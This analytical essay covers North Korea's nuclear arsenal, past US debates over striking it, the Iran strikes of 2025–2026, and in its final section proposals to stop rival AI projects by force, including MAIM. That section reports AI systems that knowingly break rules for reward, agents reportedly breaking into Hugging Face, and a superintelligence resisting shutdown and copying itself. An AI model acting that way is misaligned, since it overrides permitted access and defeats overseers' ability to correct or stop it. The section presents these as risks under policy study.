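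In September 2023 North Korea's parliament added the policy of building up nuclear forces to the constitution, which had described the country as a nuclear-armed state since 2012. Kim said that the policy was now permanent and that nobody was allowed to "flout" it, according to DW's *North Korea enshrines nuclear weapons in constitution* (2023). He could presumably have the constitution changed again, but doing so would hurt him politically because he has presented the arsenal as his main achievement.

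### The treaty with Russia

In 1994 Russia announced that it would not honour its old defence treaty with North Korea. In June 2024 Vladimir Putin signed a new one in Pyongyang. Under the new treaty, if an armed invasion puts either country in a state of war, the other must provide military and other help without delay, by all the means it has. Russia could argue that a single air raid was not an invasion, and the obligation is subject to each country's own laws. Even so, anyone planning a strike now has to consider what Russia might do.

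North Korea has sent troops and missiles to help Russia fight Ukraine. The commander of US forces in Korea said in 2025 that Russia was sharing more space, nuclear and missile-related technology in return. In September 2024, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov said that denuclearising North Korea "no longer makes any sense" (Michigan Public, *South Korea ditches 'denuclearization-first' strategy. What will Pyongyang do next?*, 2026).

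Russia's change of policy also weakened sanctions. The Security Council could impose them in 2006 because Russia and China voted for them, but in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored compliance. Several governments afterwards set up their own monitoring team. That team and research groups accuse Russia and China of breaching the sanctions by supplying fuel to North Korea and buying its coal, which both countries deny.

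### The arsenal in 2026

In January 2026 North Korea had about 60 assembled warheads and enough fissile material for at least 90, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI. Many reports still give 50 warheads, a figure from the Federation of American Scientists' *North Korean Nuclear Weapons, 2024* (2024). Kristensen and Korda also helped to write that paper, so the difference reflects an update more than a disagreement. In August Trump put the number at 57 without giving a source.

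*North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* (Jung, 2025) reports a much higher estimate from a South Korean think tank, based on known production rates and the recent expansion of North Korea's plants.

The uncertainty about the size of North Korea's arsenal comes mostly from uranium. SIPRI's yearbook puts the plutonium stock at about 40 kilograms, enough for six or seven bombs at 6 kilograms each. It puts the stock of highly enriched uranium at 330 to 1,860 kilograms at the start of 2025, enough for 13 to 74 bombs at roughly 25 kilograms each. The uranium range is so wide because outsiders can watch the reactor that makes plutonium but cannot count centrifuges in plants they may not know about.

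Production is also accelerating. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said in January that the North was making enough nuclear material each year for 10 to 20 weapons (The Star, *North produces enough nuclear material a year for 10-20 weapons*, 2026). When Hecker saw the first centrifuge hall in 2010, he thought it could supply enough for one or two a year.

An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each weapon would be very unlikely to disarm North Korea, whether the arsenal held 60 weapons or 150. The strike would miss an average of three weapons out of 60, or seven or eight out of 150. Missing seven or eight would mean many more deaths than missing three.

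Finding the weapons has become harder too. North Korea tested two solid-fuel intercontinental missiles, the Hwasong-18 in 2023 and the Hwasong-19 in 2024, and displayed a third, the Hwasong-20, in October 2025. Crews can fire these sooner after leaving a tunnel than they can fire the older liquid-fuel missiles. Many of North Korea's shorter-range missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. Kristensen and Korda list more than 100 launchers for one medium-range type, the Hwasong-7. An attacker cannot tell from above which missiles have nuclear warheads, so the conventional ones in effect serve as decoys.

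The threat to the United States itself is less certain. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in 2025 that North Korea had ten or fewer intercontinental missiles and could have 50 by 2035. There is no public evidence that it has a working warhead for them. Most of its warheads are probably simpler, lower-yield designs, with only a few thermonuclear.

### What Kim said in 2026

A North Korean report on the ruling party's congress in February described the country's nuclear status as "irreversible and permanent". In March Kim argued that nuclear weapons had prevented war and so let the country concentrate on economic growth, housing and living standards, according to Defense Magazine's *North Korea’s Irreversible Nuclear Doctrine*. American negotiators had long argued instead that North Korea could prosper if it gave up the weapons. By then the United States and Israel had gone to war with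 Iran, and North Korean state media credited the country's "nuclear shield and sword" with sparing it a similar attack, as the Gulf Times' *Why North Korea's nuclear arsenal is a growing worry* notes.

In June Kim claimed that North Korea's capacity to make weapons-grade material had more than doubled in five years. On 25 November he toured two production plants, one newly opened and one being enlarged. Days earlier, he had not responded to an offer from Trump to meet during a trip to China. State media published photographs of dense rows of what looked like centrifuges and of halls displaying what were probably warheads, but did not give the plants' locations. These details come from an Associated Press report, *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (Kim and Kim 2026). The year before, South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, had said that the North was running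 four enrichment plants every day.

During the tour Kim also called for low-yield battlefield nuclear weapons, citing the border with South Korea. Spreading such weapons among front-line units would give an attacker more places to search. It would also put more officers in charge of them, and in a war some of those officers might have to decide whether to fire the weapons or risk losing them.

Trump told the *New York Post* that Kim had not ignored him and that the two days of the China summit had been very busy.

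### Deterrence and missile defence

The main policy is now deterrence. In 2022 Washington and Seoul promised an "overwhelming and decisive response" to any North Korean nuclear attack. In April 2023 the United States agreed to consult South Korea on nuclear planning, and South Korea restated its commitment not to build its own bomb. Deterrence requires only that Kim expect some American or South Korean weapons to reach him, which is far easier to achieve than destroying all of his. It could still fail if he misjudges a crisis or believes he is about to lose power anyway.

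Missile defence might stop a small attack on the United States. The American system has 44 interceptors, in Alaska and California. If its operators fired four at each incoming warhead, they would run out after 11 warheads, and North Korea may have ten missiles. If each interceptor had a 55 per cent chance of success (an invented figure) and failures were independent, four together would stop a warhead about 96 per cent of the time, and the chance of stopping all ten would be about two in three. Fifty missiles, or ten with several warheads each, would outnumber the interceptors. North Korea claimed to have tested a multiple-warhead missile in June 2024, though outside analysts thought the test had failed.

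RBC-Ukraine's *North Korea's nuclear weapons could bypass US missile defense* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that North Korea is close to being able to get past US missile defenses. Trump's answer is a much larger system, Golden Dome, which would cost an estimated $1.2 trillion, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Neither system would do much to protect Seoul, which is close enough for North Korea to attack with short-range missiles and artillery.

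### South Korea's plans to strike first

South Korea still plans for the possible use of force. It keeps both Kill Chain, its system for pre-emptive strikes on launchers, and its plan to retaliate against the North's leaders. In October 2024 it set up a strategic command to run these forces and paraded the Hyunmoo-5, a conventional missile with a warhead of about eight tonnes, designed to destroy deep bunkers.

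None of this could disarm North Korea. The aim is to reduce the number of missiles that arrive. Suppose that the North will attack with probability q if left alone, killing D people, and that a first strike would leave it with a fraction r of its weapons, which it would certainly fire. Waiting then costs qD lives on average and striking costs rD, so striking first saves lives only if

q > r

If half the North's weapons would survive a first strike, South Korea would have to be more than 50 per cent sure that an attack was coming before striking. Nobody could be that sure years in advance, but somebody might be in a crisis, if launchers were leaving their tunnels and orders to fire had been intercepted. Pre-emption can therefore make sense against an arsenal too large for a preventive strike. The calculation leaves out deaths from conventional fighting and assumes that the North would fire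 every weapon it could.

The estimate of q is the weak point. Solid-fuel missiles give less warning, so South Korean commanders would have to decide faster and with less evidence. North Korea's 2022 law also allows it to fire if it expects an attack. In a crisis, each side could see the other preparing to pre-empt and conclude that it had to strike first.

### Whether to accept a nuclear North Korea

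In July 2026 South Korea stopped making complete and immediate denuclearisation its first demand. Chung announced that Seoul would first seek a freeze on the North's programme and offer concessions in return for steps short of disarmament. Davenport (2025) reports in *South Korea Outlines Denuclearization Steps* that President Lee had outlined the idea a year earlier. Reductions would follow the freeze, and full denuclearisation would come last.

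At the rate that Lee gave in January, a five-year freeze would keep North Korea from producing material for 50 to 100 weapons. The freeze would be difficult to verify because inspectors would need access to every enrichment plant, including any that North Korea has never declared. Its refusal to list its sites was already a problem at Hanoi.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only states that tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so North Korea cannot acquire that status without an amendment. The practical question is whether other governments should treat North Korea as they treat India and Pakistan, by accepting that it has nuclear weapons and dropping the demand that it disarm.

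Those in favour of dropping the demand argue that it no longer achieves anything and prevents talks that might reduce the risk of war. An analyst quoted by DW argues that stabilising relations and reducing the risk of conflict would have to come before limits on the arsenal. Kim has said that he would return to talks if Washington dropped its "hostile policy" and respected his country's nuclear status. In September 2025 he told his parliament that North Korea would "never ever" give up its weapons but could discuss "genuine peaceful coexistence" with the United States, according to the Arms Control Association.

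Opponents reply that acceptance would reward a state for leaving the treaty to build a bomb, and would weaken the case for sanctions. They add that it might encourage South Korea to build its own bomb, which most South Koreans already favour in polls. This last argument is the strongest, though the pressure in South Korea comes more from the North's weapons and doubts about American protection than from what diplomats call the North.

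The US government has not settled the matter. In a joint statement with Japan and South Korea, it repeated its commitment to complete denuclearisation, but Trump often calls North Korea a "nuclear power", and his 2025 National Security Strategy did not mention the country. When a reporter asked him about the denuclearisation goal in August 2026, he did not comment on it, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 26, 2026* (2026).

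The same institute thinks North Korea is unlikely to negotiate on the basis of a freeze. Lee Ho-ryung, a researcher at a South Korean government think tank, told Michigan Public that Seoul's new policy differs little in substance from the old one, and that Pyongyang knows this. *What Kim Jong Un’s latest nuclear tour signals about his stance* (Panda, 2026) is a little more hopeful, suggesting that the November tour may have signaled what kind of arms control Kim would be willing to discuss. But during the same tour Kim rejected the idea of seeking "recognition" from other countries, according to *Kim Jong Un inspects nuke facilities, says not seeking 'recognition' from anyone* (Zwirko, 2026). If he means it, the offer to accept his arsenal may achieve less than its supporters hope.

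## Which change closed the military option

Americans in or close to government argued about striking North Korea in 1994, 2003, 2006 and 2017, but no president ordered a strike. Writers usually attribute this to one of five things: the artillery facing Seoul, the loss of the plutonium in 2003, the nuclear test of 2006, the arsenal North Korea had by 2017, or the opposition of South Korea and China. A good explanation has to account for why Washington held back in 1994, when the target was easiest to destroy, and why the debate returned in 2017, when a strike was far more dangerous.

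### The guns facing Seoul

North Korea's artillery is the usual explanation for why the United States did not attack in 1994. Perry's own account supports this, since he says he shelved the plan because he feared retaliation. DW's *North Korea watches and learns as US attacks Iran* (2026) cites 38 North's view that the threat to Seoul deterred the United States that year, and adds that Iran could never threaten anything as extreme.

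North Korea's artillery could hit Seoul throughout this period, so it can explain why a strike was always dangerous, but not why people in Washington became more or less willing to launch one. The argument also continued after 1994. Perry himself proposed a strike in 2006, and officials debated another in 2017. In the inequality s × H > C, the artillery kept C high, but by 2017 missiles that could reach American cities had raised H for Americans.

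### The plutonium leaves the pond

The loss of the plutonium as a target did more than any other change to reduce what a raid could achieve. Americans stopped proposing raids on the plutonium after mid-2003, as we would expect if this loss mattered most. The 2006 proposal was to strike one missile, and the "bloody nose" proposal of 2017 was to strike a single site, mainly to make a point.

This explanation fails for the first weeks of 2003, when the rods were still in a pond whose location planners knew, yet Bush did not bomb it. Failing to locate every target also does not reliably prevent an attack. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear sites in the 1991 Gulf War without knowing about all of them, and that some escaped.

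*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models what happens when a state can hide its progress toward a bomb. If its rival can see every step, the threat of preventive war deters the attempt and nobody fights. If the rival can't see, the state may be tempted to build the bomb in secret and present it as an accomplished fact. North Korea's centrifuge hall looks like an example of such secret work. Because the rival knows the state may be hiding a program, it may attack without conclusive evidence, as the United States seems to have done in Iraq in 2003.

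The plutonium fits the model badly. North Korea trucked the fuel rods across Yongbyon in view of American satellites, then told visiting Americans that it had reprocessed them. Monitoring deters a project only if the country watching would rather fight than let it finish. In early 2003, the United States was not willing to fight North Korea over the plutonium, with American forces massed around Iraq and Seoul opposed to war.

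### The first test

The 2006 test is the easiest change to date, but it is the weakest explanation. It proved that North Korea could set off a device, not that it could deliver a weapon, and American planners had already assumed for years that North Korea had a bomb or two. Kanter turned against a strike for that reason in January 2003, almost four years before the test. Bush ruled out an attack two days after the test, but he had shown no sign of ordering one before.

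There is a theoretical case for treating the first bomb as the end of the matter. In the model by Bas and Coe, no war occurs once the rival has nuclear weapons. Let p be the watching state's chance of winning a war from then on, and let a and b be the costs of war to the watcher and the rival, all as shares of whatever is in dispute. War is worth p − a to the watcher, and the rival will let it have up to p + b to avoid fighting. Both therefore prefer war's alternative whenever the watcher's share falls between

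p − a and p + b

If p is 0.5 and each cost is 0.3 (both invented values), any division that gives the watcher between 20 and 80 per cent is better for both sides than fighting. Such divisions also exist before the bomb, but the commitment problem can prevent a deal at that stage. After the bomb, the model contains no further shift in power to cause that problem.

The situation in Korea shifted further in 2017, when North Korea tested an intercontinental missile. Until then, its bombs might have reached Seoul but posed little threat to American cities such as Denver. Governments have also considered attacking states that already had nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann notes that the Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear sites in 1969, five years after China's first test.

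### An arsenal that could survive

North Korea's mobile missiles and growing stock of warheads best explain why the military option has been closed in the years since 2017. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each weapon would still expect to miss some, and a few surviving weapons would be enough to destroy a city.

The war that began in Iran on 28 February 2026 adds some evidence about how hard launchers are to destroy. According to *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War*, an analysis from the Korea Economic Institute of America, Iran had dispersed its mobile launchers and underground depots well enough to prevent American and Israeli aircraft from destroying them all. Iran's missiles carried conventional warheads, so the attackers could tolerate missing some. North Korea's tunnels are deeper and its terrain is more mountainous than Iran's.

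The arsenal can't explain the earlier restraint, though. By 2017 the United States had gone 23 years without striking, and for most of that time North Korea had few bombs or none. The arsenal doesn't explain 2017 well either, because the debate over striking was most intense when the North could probably already have hit Seoul or Tokyo with a nuclear weapon. American officials seem to have reacted more to the prospect of losing an American city than to the survivability of the arsenal.

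### South Korea and China

Park and Kidron (2026), in *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)*, argue that the deciding factor is whether a neighbouring state will accept the losses a war would bring. Israel was willing to and stopped programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran, while South Korea was not, and North Korea got the bomb. In their account, force was never an option for any of the three South Korean presidents who governed before the 2006 test.

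Their main source for 1994 is Kim Young-sam, who wrote in his memoir that he summoned Ambassador Laney and protested to Clinton that a war would be "a sin before history and the Korean people". Fourteen years after the crisis, according to a leaked American cable, he privately told a diplomat that he regretted his protest. It probably did not reverse a decision to strike, since by Poneman's account Perry never proposed the strike, but it may have strengthened doubts that American officials already had.

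Fuhrmann reports that South Korea seriously considered its own raid on Yongbyon as early as 1991, under Kim's predecessor. Its later refusal was not really a separate cause, because South Koreans objected to a war largely on account of North Korea's guns. Their objections also didn't bind Washington. The 2006 proposal avoided South Korean territory so that the United States could act without Seoul's agreement.

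Chung-in Moon (2026) points out in *Implications of the Iran War for Security on the Korean Peninsula* that Israel, which has influential supporters in the United States, pressed for the attack on Iran. No comparable ally is pressing for an attack on North Korea, and there is no strong American lobby for overthrowing Kim. Moon, who advised a former South Korean president, also calls the current government in Seoul an effective deterrent to American action.

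Chinese protection explains the timing less well. In June 1994, when Perry set the strike aside, China was reportedly warning Kim Il-sung not to count on its veto. Moon thinks that China and Russia would "almost certainly" intervene militarily today if the United States tried to overthrow Kim Jong-un. Experts quoted in The Korea Times' *After Iran strikes, N. Korea sees decapitation threat as 'much more real'* think Pyongyang has concluded that they would not, because both powers offered Iran and Venezuela only diplomatic support. North Korea does have a defence treaty with Russia and sent troops to fight for it, so Moscow would find it harder to stand aside. But these ties have been a reason for restraint only since 2024, so they don't explain the restraint in 1994 or 2003.

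### Taking each cause away

Without North Korea's artillery, Perry would probably have proposed the strike to Clinton in 1994, and Seoul would have had much less reason to object. If the fuel rods had still been in the cooling pond in 2006, he and Carter would have had a far better target than one missile. Little would have changed without the nuclear test that October. If North Korea had not had mobile launchers and spare warheads in 2017, the officials who wanted to act might have had a workable plan, provided they could find the bombs.

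On this evidence, artillery kept the United States from attacking while an attack could still have worked, both directly and through its effect on Seoul. After North Korea moved the plutonium in the first half of 2003, force could no longer keep it from getting the bomb, and its later arsenal made that close to permanent. If North Korea really did hide enough plutonium for a bomb or two before 1992, even the strike considered in 1994 would have come too late to keep it from having any bombs, though not too late to keep it from having dozens.

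### Other programmes, other outcomes

Other governments faced the same decision, and some of them attacked.

| Target | State of the programme | Possible reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 | One French-supplied reactor, far from a bomb | Limited, with Iraq already at war with Iran | Israel destroyed the reactor, and Iraq started a secret weapons programme |
| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria, 2007 | One reactor built with North Korean help, not yet running | Missiles, which Syria did not use | Israel wrecked the reactor, and Syria bulldozed the site |
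| China's nuclear sites, early 1960s | Close to a first test | War with a very large country | The United States did not strike, and China tested in 1964 |
| Iran, June 2025 | Several enrichment plants and a large uranium stockpile, but no bomb | Missiles and drones | Israel and the United States wrecked the known plants but lost track of the uranium |
| Iran, from 28 February 2026 | A damaged programme and missing uranium | Missiles and drones | The attackers killed many leaders, but the government survived |

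The two Israeli raids on reactors, in Iraq and Syria, killed few people. Fuhrmann puts the dead at Osirak, the Iraqi reactor, at ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. Each country had only one important nuclear building to destroy, neither was about to get a bomb, and neither posed a threat comparable to North Korea's threat to Seoul.

Israel asked George W. Bush to bomb the Syrian reactor before doing so alone. Bush later wrote that the air force could have destroyed it "no sweat", but he refused because bombing a country without warning or an announced justification would cause severe blowback. He had also passed up a strike on Yongbyon in early 2003, and his refusal to hit a much easier target in Syria suggests that North Korea's guns were not the only thing holding him back. The episode also supports Park and Kidron, since the neighbour in danger acted after its distant ally refused.

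Kennedy worried a great deal about a Chinese bomb. His officials considered using tactical nuclear weapons against China's nuclear plants, or sending saboteurs from Taiwan to destroy them. Fuhrmann thinks they held back partly because they expected the military consequences to be too severe. Unlike North Korea, China had no foreign capital within artillery range, so other military dangers can also deter an attack.

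Park and Kidron have weaker support for their claim that Israel stopped three programmes. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) uses new Iraqi sources to reconstruct what followed Israel's 1981 raid. The raid forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route, but it also set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Although that programme was grossly inefficient, Iraq was on the threshold of a bomb ten years later, when the Gulf War interrupted the programme.

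According to *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief also by Braut-Hegghammer, the Iraqi reactor was meant to teach Iraqis how to run a better one later, not to make plutonium for weapons. She suggests that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the target's programme is. A beginner may decide that rebuilding costs too much. A country that can already make its own fissile material can rebuild quickly, has influential people invested in the programme, and has another reason to want a deterrent after the strike. By that reasoning, a strike on North Korea would have had the best chance of ending its programme in the early 1980s, while it was still building its reactor, but the CIA then thought the reactor was probably for civilian use.

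### What the statistics show

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected all the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear sites of another state that had no nuclear weapons. Using statistical tests, they found that an attack or a serious plan was more likely if the two states had already had a violent conflict, if the target was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policies were opposed. The coefficient for violent conflict is 2.845, almost three times its standard error of 1.006. Other researchers reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same figures.

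North Korea met all three conditions in 1994, and the United States considered a strike. But the prospect of retaliation did not deter states in their data, which is harder to reconcile with Korea. In the later survey, Fuhrmann says that fear of the military consequences was part of what stopped the United States from attacking in Korea and China. The discrepancy may come partly from the data set, which includes serious plans as well as actual attacks. States may consider a strike because of the danger posed by a rival's bomb, and the risk of retaliation may matter mainly when a president has to decide whether to order one.

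Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, judged an attack on Iran less likely than the news coverage implied. Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war, whereas the only two peacetime strikes since 1941, on Iraq and Syria, had each followed several wars between the attacker and the target. The forecast held for 13 years, until the strikes of June 2025. By then its main condition no longer applied, because Israel and Iran had fired at each other directly in 2024.

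In 16 attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007, peacetime raids modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime raids did less because attackers missed or did not know where to aim. The raids that worked took place well before the target was close to having a bomb.

Unfortunately, states tend to attack late. In Bas and Coe's model, the watching state waits until the bomb seems imminent, which is when a strike achieves least. They find that a programme's progress and intelligence estimates of it explain how most real confrontations went. They also conclude that better monitoring may encourage proliferation. This is presumably because a state that expects to be warned in time can wait longer before attacking, which makes starting a programme safer.

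### The zone of immunity

Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister in 2011 and 2012, argued that Iran was entering a "zone of immunity" by adding centrifuges, uranium and sites, and by protecting them better. Once inside, he said, Iran could build a bomb whenever it chose. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes him defining the zone as the point "beyond which Israel might not be technically capable of launching a surgical operation". Iran's leader had not yet ordered a bomb. But in a passage reproduced in Emptywheel's *Iran Moves Toward Opening Parchin to IAEA* (2012), Barak said the dividing line might come when dispersal and protection made a strike impractical, rather than when Iran decided to build a weapon.

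Barak was thinking of Fordow, an enrichment plant that Iran had just started up. Katz, in *Barak*, describes it as buried close to 100 metres under a mountain. In The Forward's *Iran Only Year Away From Bomb*, Barak says the world has "probably three quarters" of a year before nobody can do anything practical about the programme. *Restraining an Ally* (2018) recounts how Israel signalled throughout 2011 and 2012 that it might attack before that time ran out, which alarmed Washington.

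Shashank Joshi criticised the idea of a zone of immunity in *What is the zone of immunity?*, published by RUSI, a British defence institute. If immunity means that an attack could not end the programme for good, Iran was already immune, since America's top general thought an Israeli raid would only delay it. If it means that an attack could not delay the programme enough, the definition requires a judgement about how much delay is enough. Adding centrifuges did not put Fordow any deeper underground, but Joshi saw two ways in which a growing programme might still bring immunity closer.

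One effect of a larger stockpile is that more material would survive a strike. If a country has enough material for n bombs, an attacker must destroy more than 1 − 1/n of it to leave less than one bomb's worth. In August 2012 Iran had about 91 kilograms of its most highly enriched uranium not committed to reactor fuel, too little for one bomb. By June 2025 it had enough for ten, according to American military testimony cited in CSIS's *Why the United States Acted Now Against Iran*, so an attacker would have had to destroy more than 90 per cent of it.

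The other is speed: a country could escape a strike if it could enrich its uranium to weapons grade and move it before anyone noticed and responded. In 2012 Joshi thought this was far off, because Iran would need months to enrich the uranium and inspectors could arrive at two hours' notice. He concluded that the zone was mainly a rhetorical device for getting allies to tighten sanctions.

The attacks of June 2025 tested Barak's claim. Israel hit the above-ground plant at Natanz and facilities at Isfahan, and the United States then dropped 14 giant bunker-busting bombs, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* says that only the United States could have carried out that mission. So Barak may have been right about Israel's limits, but he was wrong that "no one" could act. Thirteen years after his deadline, the campaign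 had destroyed or badly damaged every known Iranian enrichment plant.

The length of the delay depends on what is measured. A leaked American intelligence assessment put the delay to a bomb at a few months. CSIS called the damage significant if measured by how long Iran would need to restore the whole programme. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* describes a continuing disagreement over whether the delay is months or years, which depends partly on whether Iran can still reach its uranium. A government that has kept enough enriched uranium for ten bombs can build one without restoring the whole programme, because it needs only one working hall of centrifuges and somewhere to make the weapon.

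Nobody outside Iran can say whether it has them. The IAEA's last estimate of the stockpile, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Iran had declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before, and inspectors were due there on the 13th. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Burying the plants protected Iran less than Barak expected, and less than the inspectors' losing track of the uranium has. North Korea likewise gained more from moving its plutonium in 2003 than from anything it did to protect the reactor.

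### Was it the missing bomb?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) confirms that nuclear sites were among the targets, but the aims were wider, and President Trump told Iranians to take over their government. The Stimson Center called it a preventive war because Iran posed no imminent threat. *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat* (Bennett, 2026) reports that the United States hit about 1,000 targets on the first day and Israel flew 700 fighter sorties. The attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other senior figures.

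Many observers concluded that Iran's mistake was to have no bomb. Andrei Lankov, a historian of North Korea in Seoul, told DW that the attack on Iran showed nuclear deterrence works. KEI expects Kim to draw the same lesson. *North Korea is relieved its nuclear weapons have prevented a fate like Iran's* (Kuhn, 2026) cites Joel Wit, a former State Department official, who found that earlier presidents had considered killing North Korea's leaders but dropped the idea because it risked a nuclear or conventional war.

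Iran's experience shows that being close to a bomb is poor protection. Researchers call the capacity to build a bomb "nuclear latency", and *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) treats it as a spectrum, with a large enrichment programme near the top. Iran was near the top, and its enemies attacked it twice in nine months. Latency may even be the most dangerous position, because the threat looks close and the target cannot yet retaliate with a nuclear weapon.

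It is harder to show that a bomb would have saved Iran, or that bombs alone protect North Korea. North Korea had at most one or two in 1994, and the United States did not attack it then either. Moon's list of differences also includes Seoul's opposition, Russia's treaty and an American military already worn down by one war. The two countries differ in too many ways for a single comparison to isolate the effect of the bomb.

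Some South Korean analysts doubt that nuclear weapons protect a leader at all. Cha Du-hyeogn of the Asan Institute told The Korea Times that North Korea's elite may be learning that Trump could have them killed whether or not they have the bomb. Go Myong-hyun, at a state-funded institute, called the American ability to remove hostile leaders real and powerful. Their examples are Iran and Venezuela, which show what American forces can do. But neither country could answer with a nuclear weapon, so the examples are very little evidence of whether an American president would risk nuclear retaliation.

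North Korea would also be a harder target. Bennett thinks American intelligence on its leaders will almost certainly never match what the attackers had on Iran's. Kuhn reports that in March 2026 North Korea's parliament amended the constitution to include the plan for automatic nuclear retaliation if the country's leaders are killed. KEI points out that Kim is more exposed than Khamenei was in one way, because North Korea has no separate centre of power that could take over. In Iran, the Revolutionary Guards and other institutions kept fighting after Khamenei died, and the government survived. Killing Kim might therefore bring down his government, but the attacker would have to hope that none of his officers fired a nuclear missile first.

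## 2023 to 2026: proposals to stop a rival's AI project by force

Since 2023 a few writers have argued that governments should also be ready to use force against AI projects. The targets would mostly be data centres, the buildings full of specialised chips where companies train and run AI models. These writers worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and even more about superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all such tasks.

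### Two reasons to stop a project

One reason for these proposals is fear of what a rival could do with superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that it would give "a decisive economic and military advantage". The usual argument is that once AI can do AI research, each model helps to build a better one, so a lead of a few months could grow very quickly in an "intelligence explosion". The leader might then gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states and keep that position. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a fear that such a state could find its enemies' submarines and mobile missiles, or build a missile defence without gaps. Other countries' nuclear weapons would then no longer protect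 them.

The other reason is fear of the AI itself. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for what they do, without knowing exactly what goals this gives them. Rendall and colleagues point to systems that already knowingly break rules to earn a reward, and cite a July 2026 test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have good reason to avoid being switched off, and could copy itself to other computers. Rendall and colleagues think people could stop it only before it became superintelligent.

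These fears call for different attacks. A government that fears its rival needs to stop only that rival's project and can continue its own. It could act quite late, as long as the rival had not yet turned its lead into power. It might not need to destroy anything if it could catch up by stealing the rival's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

A government that fears losing control of AI has to stop every project, including its own. A careless developer in second place is as much a target as the leader, and the government also has to act earlier. Theft adds to the danger by creating a second copy of a dangerous model. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre for safety but kept building superintelligence at home, it would remove only part of the danger.

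### Yudkowsky's enforced ban

The best-known early proposal came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In *TIME* in March 2023, he called for an international limit on the computing power anyone could use to train a model, with no exception for governments or armed forces. He wrote that members of the agreement should be willing to destroy from the air any large cluster of chips built by a country outside it, even at some risk of nuclear war. The limit would have applied equally to American companies, and he did not single out China.

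One practical advantage of his proposal over the later ones is that nobody has to judge how close a project is to superintelligence. The trigger is the amount of computing power, which outsiders can at least try to measure. But the proposal depends on a treaty among the countries that most want to build the technology, and without one, an air strike would just be one country attacking another.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

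*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, made a proposal that needs no treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. They argued that the great powers are already close to a situation in which none dares to try for sole control of superintelligence, because its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They called this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

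A worried state would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres or their power supply only if those failed. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to tell each other these steps in advance. They also want data centres built far from cities and open to some outside scrutiny, so that an attack would be less likely to kill many people or start a war by mistake.

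The comparison with the Cold War is partly misleading, because nuclear deterrence rests on a threat to retaliate, which no state has to carry out unless another attacks first. Under MAIM, a state may have to carry out its threat by launching a preventive strike on a rival that has not yet harmed anyone.

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three premises. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, treats the United States as the leader and China as the potential attacker, though the logic works for any pair of rivals:

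1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If so, China will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months.
3. If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

If all three hold, the United States will not develop superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and his co-authors make a separate claim that such a standoff is the safest course available.

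### What China would expect to lose

Delaney puts the probability of the first premise at about 70 per cent. The premise requires China to lose nearly all its power, meaning that the Communist Party falls or China stops being a great power, and to see this coming. He thinks China probably would see it coming, because its intelligence services are good and American AI companies are unlikely to keep their secrets from them.

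If AI improved too suddenly, China might notice too late to respond, but if it improved slowly, the United States might never gain a decisive lead. Delaney thinks that progress over months to years would leave China time to respond. But many influential people in China doubt that current kinds of model will ever lead to superintelligence, and a spy who steals a laboratory's plans still cannot tell his government how the technology will affect the balance of power.

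The main argument against the premise is that China has nuclear weapons. Delaney points out that a country can keep its nuclear command system off outside networks, and that more exotic methods, such as swarms of tiny drones that jam the launchers, would probably leave dozens of warheads usable. James Fearon, who gave the standard account of the commitment problem, contributed a chapter to RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues there that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome a nuclear power's countermeasures.

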